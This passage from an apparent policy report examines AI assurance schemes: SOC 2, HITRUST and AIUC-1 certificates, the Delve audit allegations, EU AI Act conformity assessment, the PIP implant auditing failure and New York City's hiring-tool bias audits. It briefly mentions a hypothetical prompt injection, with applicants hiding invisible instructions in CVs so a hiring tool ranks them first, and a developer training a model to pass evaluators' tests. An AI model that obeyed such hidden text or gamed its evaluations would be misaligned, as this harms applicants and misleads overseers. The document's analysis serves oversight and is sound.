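The strength of that reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. If another insurer carried most of the risk, AIUC would lose future business by issuing a careless certificate but would not bear most of the payout, so its incentive to be strict would be weaker than the founders suggest.

If the bank's chatbot vendor produced each of these documents in turn, the bank could draw different conclusions from them:

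| Document | What the bank may infer | What it may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has working routines for managing AI risks | The chatbot resists attacks |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm tested the listed controls over a past period | The controls cover attacks specific to AI, unless the report lists them |
| HITRUST AI security certificate | An assessor checked prescribed security controls, and HITRUST reviewed the work | Every control is fully in place, or the chatbot's answers are safe |
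| AIUC-1 certificate | The named agent went through test attacks as well as an audit | The vendor's other agents, or a much-changed version of this one, would pass |

### Pressure from customers and insurers

No law requires the bank's vendor to buy any of these documents. Vendors usually buy one because a customer asks for it. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Scytale, which sells compliance software, advertised on billboards and an LED truck during New York's tech week in June 2026. Its message to startups was that their prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report and they did not have one.

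Scytale has an obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but companies do spend heavily to solve it. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* put annual recurring revenue at about $220 million for Vanta, the largest seller of audit-preparation software in its comparison, when Vanta raised money in 2025. Its rival Drata had about $98 million in January of that year. These sums measure spending on software rather than on audits, so they are only a rough guide to the number of audits, and they don't measure their quality.

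Buyers' demands may not push vendors towards the most rigorous option. Among HITRUST's new customers, the share choosing the 43-requirement assessment rose from 47.6 percent in 2023 to 67.7 percent in 2025. HITRUST regards this assessment as a starting point, and two-thirds of its customers still hold the demanding r2 certificate. But a vendor whose customers ask only for "a HITRUST certificate" has little commercial reason to go further. Buyers could change this by specifying the level they want.

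Most of the available figures for AIUC-1 count its supporters rather than certified agents. Schellman referred to a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders, and Sensiba to more than 250. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents, so their support may turn into demand. Vendors can also show the AIUC-1 mark on a Cloud Security Alliance registry, which makes it easier for buyers to notice when a vendor they are talking to lacks the mark and a competitor has it.

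Insurers have so far mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, names AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the companies that sought regulators' approval to do so. AIUC instead wants to make certified agents insurable. In Fortune (2025), its co-founder Rune Kvist cited as precedents the testing laboratories for electrical appliances and the crash tests for cars that insurers helped to create, and said that carmakers like Toyota do not do the crash testing themselves.

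ElevenLabs already has insurance for its voice agents, and AiNews reports that AIUC-1 certification made the company eligible. Eligibility gives a vendor a reason to pass the tests once, but the effect on its conduct would last only if a poor quarterly test result raised the premium or threatened the cover. A few years of claims would show whether the agents that did best in the tests cost insurers less.

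### Whether certified companies improve

The best figures on changed practice come from HITRUST, which benefits if they are favorable. In 2025, the average i1 assessment led to 5.2 corrective action plans, but the average for returning customers was 2.6. For e1 the figures were 0.5 and 0.3, and for r2 they were 7.2 and 6.4. The lower averages for returning customers are consistent with companies fixing the faults that assessors found.

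The same result would also appear if companies with many faults gave up and did not return. HITRUST compared returning customers with all customers rather than with their own earlier results, so the averages cannot separate the two explanations. Companies may also have learned what assessors look for. Still, the controls include reviewing who has access to a system and locking accounts after repeated failed logins, and a company that starts doing these things to satisfy the assessor is probably somewhat safer.

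HITRUST also reports that the share of all assessments with at least one corrective action plan fell from 65 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025. Much of that fall probably comes from the growing popularity of e1, the smallest assessment. Only 28 percent of e1 assessments included a plan, so the overall share falls as e1 becomes more common, even if no company improves. The share fell by only 3.6 points among r2 assessments and rose slightly among e1 assessments.

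### The 99.62 percent claim

HITRUST's best-known figure is a "99.62% breach-free rate" for 2025. The longer, more careful wording in its report is that 99.62% of certified environments *did not report* a breach. An environment is the part of a company's systems that the certificate covers, so a company that lost customer data from another system would still count as breach-free.

HITRUST learns about breaches in three ways. Its contracts oblige certified companies to report them, assessors ask holders of the two-year r2 certificate after one year, and HITRUST's staff watch public sources. The first method depends on the company being honest and alert. The second is better, but it applies only to r2 holders. Late discovery is a problem for all three. HITRUST cites an average of 279 days to identify a healthcare breach, so a typical intrusion that began in April 2025 would have been discovered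 only in January 2026.

HITRUST gives percentages without saying how many environments it counted. If it counted 1,000, about four reported a breach in 2025, two fewer than the year before, when 99.41 percent reported none. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

HITRUST compares its figure with surveys in which 40 percent or more of companies reported breaches, but those surveys measure something different. The British government's survey, which reported 43 percent, counted any "breach or attack" on a business within 12 months, including attacks that may have failed. Another asked whether companies had experienced a breach, apparently without a time limit. A third covered only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which have far more systems to attack than a single certified environment. HITRUST gives no figure for similar uncertified environments at similar companies,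 with the same definition of a breach and the same duty to report it.

HITRUST's other comparison has a similar weakness. None of the 50 largest healthcare breaches on the US government's public list in 2025 occurred in a certified environment. But if certified environments made up 1 percent of the places where such a breach could happen, and certification had no effect, the chance of finding none among the 50 would still be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If they made up 5 percent, the chance would be about 8 percent, and the result would start to be informative.

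Self-selection could produce a figure like 99.62 percent even if certification didn't change how any company behaved. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 200 are careful and have a 0.4 percent chance of a breach each year, while the other 800 are careless and have a 5 percent chance. If only the careful ones apply, about 99.6 percent of certified companies will be free of breaches in a given year, compared with 95 percent of the rest. HITRUST also rejects weak applicants that fall below its pass mark, which strengthens the effect.

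A certificate can help a bank choose a careful vendor even if earning it didn't make the vendor more careful. But anyone who hopes certification will make careless companies careful needs to know whether it changes how companies behave. To test this, researchers could follow companies whose largest customer suddenly starts to require a certificate, and compare their breaches with those of similar companies whose customers don't require one.

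### When the worst sites want the seal most

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, whose seal told visitors that a website met certain privacy standards. Edelman took a list of about half a million popular websites from an internet provider's records for January 2006 and noted which carried the seal. Edelman then measured the sites' trustworthiness independently, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose automated tests looked for spyware in a site's downloads and for spam after someone gave the site an email address.

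By this measure, 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. A significant difference remained when Edelman looked only at commercial sites with many features, which have more opportunities to misbehave and perhaps more reason to buy a seal. Those traits therefore don't fully explain the gap.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify how sites behaved, so a bad site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one. An unfamiliar site that sent spam also had more to gain from the seal than a well-known retailer, which didn't need one to reassure its customers. BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern.

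The study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, and spyware and spam are not quite what TRUSTe certified. The websites it studied are also from twenty years ago. But the mechanism should apply to AI vendors too, and it suggests that the work needed to pass matters more when most of it falls on careless companies. A vendor with poor security would have to do a lot of work to meet 387 requirements in front of an assessor whose work someone else reviews. If it can get an acceptable document in a few days with little scrutiny, it has more reason to want one than a vendor that already has a good reputation.

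### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver published allegations against Delve, a startup whose software helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates quickly. The post, *Delve*, alleged that the startup gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. It also alleged that the startup in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the auditors, described as Indian "certification mills" behind American shell companies, simply signed them. According to Sacra, the allegations involve 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports.

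Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. Customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve described the pre-written board minutes as templates for customers to correct and complete, and said that reports look alike because the standards behind them are the same. According to Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, the company later said that the evidence pointed to "a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower", and that it was removing from its network audit firms that fell short of its standards.

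No court or regulator appears to have settled the matter. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the commentator Blake Oliver had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously. Similar wording across reports is weak evidence of fraud, for the reason Delve gives. Stronger evidence would be a report of a test or meeting that the customer's own records show never happened.

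Even Delve's own account shows where such an arrangement is vulnerable. Delve promises customers a fast result, supplies the templates, organises the evidence and introduces many customers to an auditor. It says customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That need not be improper, since a company normally writes the description of its own systems in a SOC 2 report. But an auditor who depends on Delve for clients has a reason not to slow the process down, and the bank that receives the report sees only the finished version.

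The bank may also carry some of the risk. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on prove flawed. Inc. reports that Delve customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms, and according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve also left Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. Customers and investors reacted within weeks to an anonymous post, but no auditor or accreditation body had raised the alarm.

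## The EU AI Act: when a certification body must approve a system

A company without a SOC 2 report may lose a customer but can still sell its product, whereas European law bars the sale of some products without a certificate from an approved body. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, extends this approach to the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Some assessments must be done by a notified body, which is a certification body that an EU member state has examined and designated for the work, but most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list don't need one.

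### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect those levels.

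To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within it and in its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

On cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address these threats:

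- poisoning of the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself

Article 15 covers both attacks and accidental changes, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls adversarial and non-adversarial factors. But the article doesn't specify how much blur in an X-ray a diagnostic system must tolerate, or how skilled an intruder it must withstand. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that legal instruments like this one set expectations without providing an operational specification for an audit.

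A provider that breaches its duties, including those in Article 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and a 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies.

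### Which systems need outside approval

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists the product laws. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes the assessment routes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the digital omnibus, revised the rules for products.

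| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |
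| AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires |

Adding AI to a Section A product does not by itself require a third-party assessment. The AI system is high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Even then, some product laws let the maker avoid the assessment by applying harmonised standards. The omnibus confirms that makers keep this option if those standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

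Section B products, which now include machinery because of the omnibus, are mostly outside the Act. EU lawmakers intend the sector laws to adopt corresponding requirements eventually. The sign-reading camera described earlier would also be in Section B if it were a safety component of a car, so Article 15's requirements would apply to its maker only through future vehicle rules.

### A face-recognition system and a hiring tool

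Suppose a company wants to sell a system that searches airport camera footage for people on a list, where the law permits this. This is remote biometric identification, the first item in Annex III. The company may assess the system itself if it fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements that the EU published without restriction. It must go to a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, or if there are no harmonised standards and the Commission has not issued its own specifications instead. If the EU published a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

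A company that needs a notified body may choose any of them. But if the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the public authority that supervises such systems on the market does the assessment instead. A company that has fully applied the standards can avoid outside assessment, even for a police system.

Once standards are available, fewer outside assessments will therefore be compulsory. This is arguably reasonable, because a detailed standard gives the company a clearer test and gives authorities something definite to check later. But no independent body has to confirm the company's claim that it applied the standard in full before the system is sold.

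Suppose a second company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, along with biometrics, among the Act's stand-alone high-risk fields. But the company selling this software always assesses itself, whether or not standards exist. Under this procedure, called internal control, it checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

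Some applicants may discover that they can get the software to rank them first by hiding an instruction in invisible text in their CV. Article 15 applies to this attack as it would to one on the face-recognition system, but before the sale only the company's own staff decide whether its defences are appropriate. An authority can later demand the documents and logs and impose a fine, but by then employers may have used the tool on thousands of people.

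If a notified body took part in a tool's assessment, the body's identification number follows the CE marking. Employers can check for this number rather than assume that the marking means an outsider approved the tool. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

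### What a notified body examines

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. The second step goes beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which can end with a certificate for the organisation alone. The provider must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

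The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its work. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This makes the assessment stronger than a review of documents, because the airport company couldn't settle doubts about its error rate by sending a longer report.

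Access to the model is much more restricted. The notified body may see the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has first exhausted all other reasonable means. This order makes sense when checking for ordinary errors, but it is poorly suited to tests that simulate an attacker with a copy of the model, because the auditor needs the parameters from the start. A notified body could argue in its request that no other method is sufficient, but whether it gets early access may depend largely on how readily providers and authorities accept that argument.

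The rules on independence are also stricter than those for most commercial certificates. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors. They may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy services that conflict with their independence. AIUC would find these conditions hard to meet because it writes a standard, tests against it and sells the related insurance.

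Even so, the provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it. The omnibus removes that choice for some systems. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission's AI Office takes responsibility for any compulsory outside assessment. The same applies to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation at once if the work is inadequate, though the provider still pays the notified body directly. The arrangement will probably cover few systems at first, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most uses listed in Annex III never need a notified body.

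### How a certificate ends

If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and the provider can't lawfully put the system on the market. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before reapplying. Few of the commercial schemes have consequences this severe.

A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. The provider can appeal.

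An AI system may change a lot in the four years before its certificate expires, so the rules on changes matter more than the expiry date. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand don't count as substantial. A provider could try to avoid new assessments by describing its future changes very broadly, so a careful notified body would ask for limits on them.

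The notified body also carries out periodic audits and may retest certified systems. The provider must give it access to the premises where the system is developed. The provider must still report changes between audits, and if it conceals one, the notified body may not learn of it until the next audit.

A member state can suspend or withdraw the designation of a notified body it finds incompetent or negligent, and the Commission can step in if the member state doesn't act. Certificates that the notified body should never have issued must then be withdrawn, while sound ones can stay valid for a time, usually if another notified body takes them over. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state bears the liability. They also face the same maximum fines as providers, according to the list of penalties reproduced by activeMind.legal.

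### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 does not define "appropriate" because EU product law normally leaves technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a standard. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity.

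For the airport company, a good standard might specify which lighting conditions to test, how to measure false matches and which attacks to simulate. If the company followed it, it would no longer have to argue from first principles that its level of robustness was appropriate. An authority could still challenge the system by showing that it did not meet the Act's requirements. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on accuracy would not help with data poisoning. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption unless the Commission has published a reference to that standard for this purpose.

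Providers can show compliance without following the standards, but a biometric provider that does so must involve a notified body. If the standardisation organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as standards. A provider that does not follow these specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

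A high-risk system with a recognised EU cybersecurity certificate is also presumed to meet whichever of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. Under the omnibus, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. This saves companies from doing similar work twice, but general software-security rules might not require testing for adversarial examples as thorough as a specialised AI standard would.

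### The timetable after the omnibus

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities were late. The EU cited both delays when it postponed the rules in the omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards, specifications and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including the airport system and the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

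The delay can last longer for systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell that design for years. This gives companies a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

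Certification also requires enough notified bodies. Member states' authorities designate these bodies under the Act, and the Commission must keep a public list of them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing those authorities, which could delay reviews of AI-enabled medical devices. To limit any shortage, the omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess the AI in products covered by those laws, if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

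A designation will also specify the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. The omnibus created separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and others for technologies such as image processing, generative AI and agents. This should prevent a body that knows only image classifiers from certifying an agent. But very few bodies may be qualified for some combinations of codes, and a provider that needs one of them could wait a long time.

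### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, doesn't need a notified body's certificate. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Providers can show how they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed it.

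Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission, which helps prevent it from learning the tests and training the model to pass them.

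The developer does not need outside evaluators in two situations. One is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The Code sets conditions for this comparison, including results on relevant benchmarks, but the developer makes the comparison itself. If it wrongly concludes that the new model qualifies, it can skip the outside evaluation that would be most likely to reveal the mistake.

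The other exception applies if the developer looks for evaluators early and can't find qualified ones. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is understandable in a field with few specialists, but a developer that offers low pay or unattractive terms may also find nobody, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms offered as well as the public call.

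After a model's release, signatories of the Code also give some independent evaluators free access for research to its most capable versions, including versions with few safety restrictions. This again does not apply if the model qualifies as similarly safe. The evaluators may find problems that a short test before release missed.

An evaluator under the Code can't refuse a certificate or stop a release. Companies may also decline to sign the Code, whereas the annual audit in Illinois law is mandatory. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and explain how it does so. Developers report their results to the AI Office, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. A poor evaluation therefore has consequences only if the developer or the Commission acts on it.

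### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Too few high-risk AI systems have been through the Act's procedure to show how well it works. Approval by notified bodies is much older than the Act, and its best-known failure involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Its notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland.

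TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's design documents and approved its quality system, the routines PIP was supposed to follow to make every implant to the approved design. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced beforehand. It never looked at PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

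The fraud ended in March 2010, when French health inspectors visited the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. PIP soon became insolvent. The women had little prospect of compensation from the company, so many sued the auditor.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditor would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

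The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also found that the procedure was meant to protect patients, but that whether a negligent notified body must compensate them depends on national law.

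In June 2017, the German court rejected Schmitt's claim because there was no sign that TÜV Rheinland had received a warning it should have acted on. In a 2020 case, the same court accepted that patients could in principle claim damages from a negligent notified body.

The French courts took longer to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 and ordered interim payments of €3,000 to each of more than 1,600 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it and that its task had been to check the quality system, not the implants.

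That defence is partly fair, because a determined fraudster can fool a competent auditor. It is less convincing about the invoices, because an auditor could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, without laboratory tests, and would have had a good chance of noticing the gap. PIP also chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which had little to gain from looking for problems.

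An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for certification and selling a cheaper one. For the airport system, an auditor could check whether the model running at the airport has the same digital fingerprint as the certified one. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the auditor could check whether the provider's computing bills fit a model of the certified size, much as TÜV Rheinland could have checked PIP's invoices against PIP's sales. The AI Act lets the notified body run further tests and gives it access to premises and necessary information. It does not expressly require surprise visits or these comparisons, so a passive notified body could still repeat much of what TÜV Rheinland did.

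### What the reforms changed, and what they cost

In 2013 the Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies for medical devices and recommended unannounced audits. The EU then replaced the old rules with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. National and EU experts jointly examine a notified body before it is designated, and manufacturers must have enough financial cover for potential claims. These rules apply alongside those of the AI Act when a medical device containing an AI system needs a notified body under the 2017 regulation.

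The new rules would have made PIP's fraud harder, though with an unannounced visit every five years, fraud could still go unnoticed between visits. They also made certification slower and more expensive. Fewer notified bodies qualified than under the old law, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022, according to the Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Manufacturers warned that hospitals would lose useful devices, especially those with small markets.

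In 2023, the EU extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including its five-year limit on certificates. Some of the complaints came from companies that want less scrutiny, but a backlog of thousands of applications also hurts careful manufacturers. The backlog also weakens a notified body's threat to refuse a certificate, because regulators who fear shortages will keep extending the deadline.

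## New York City's audit law for hiring tools: what employers did

Employers in New York City have needed independent audits of their AI hiring tools since July 2023, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk AI will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The city's Local Law 144 covers bias, not robustness or security. Auditors compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but they don't have to check whether an applicant can fool it with hidden text in a CV. The law is relevant here because researchers and a state auditor have measured how employers and the city responded to it.

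### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, although the employer does not have to offer one.

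The employer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. In April 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and an interview and a written test 30 percent each, the law applies. Swapping the weights of the score and the interview would take the employer outside the law, even though the same software would be scoring the same applicants.

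An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so fines for a full year could reach about $547,000, not including any for missing notices. But the law sets no penalty for a bad audit result. Under it, an employer may publish evidence that its tool strongly favours one group and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

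### One impact ratio, worked through

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. For a tool that selects which applicants move forward, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84.

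American employers usually compare such a ratio with 0.8 because, under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. If the tool had advanced nine fewer Black applicants, the ratio would have fallen just below 0.8.

The calculation leaves out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, which is 250 people in this example. If just 22 of them were rejected Black applicants, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the true ratio would also be below 0.8. The auditor must report the number of people left out but does not have to estimate how they could change the result.

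When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, then compares those shares. In the city's example, a tool that rates "culture fit" scores 75 percent of Hispanic men above the median and 25 percent of Asian women, whose impact ratio is therefore 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so a few people's scores could change that ratio considerably.

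Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. In the same example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, tying with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above it, the benchmark would have risen to 100 percent and every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, but these four men make up 2.4 percent of the 168 applicants.

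### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

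These numbers are low, and the sample probably overrepresents employers that posted audit reports. The researchers drew it from companies that hired Cornell graduates, large internship providers, and employers they had identified in a pilot study that searched for audit reports. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

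The trained students who searched for audit reports may have missed some. The total of 18 includes two that a follow-up survey of employers found. Employers put the documents in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and downloadable files, often next to privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that the students identified as audit reports were audit reports, and applicants without their training would probably do worse.

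### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues do not say that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. It might also never have heard of the law, or have decided to hide a bad result. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

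The compliance rate is unknown because there is no figure for how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 reports would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9 percent if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some of them were surely right, but the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. At least one employer published an audit even though it insisted that its tool was not covered.

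Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found more reports, but this problem remained. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for roughly ten companies in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or about 2 percent of the list.

Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could then no longer escape the law by relying less on a doubtful tool, so they would lose that incentive to do so. The change still seems worthwhile, because an outsider can check a tool's output much more easily than how a hiring manager weighs it.

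### Why the published results look so good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that in their experience many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, so the published ratios may not mean that hiring tools are fairer than critics fear. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas before the Cornell search began, and did not answer the researchers' questions.

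An employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants and federal regulators could use the figures against it. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If an employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying the city's maximum fine for a year, the expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500. If publishing a poor ratio adds just 2 percentage points to its risk of a settlement the size of iTutorGroup's, the expected cost of publishing is higher, at $7,300.

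The city could encourage employers to publish their audits by barring the use of published audits in court, but victims of discrimination would then lose useful evidence. It could also make fines more likely for employers that don't publish, which would not have that drawback.

### What the auditors had to work with

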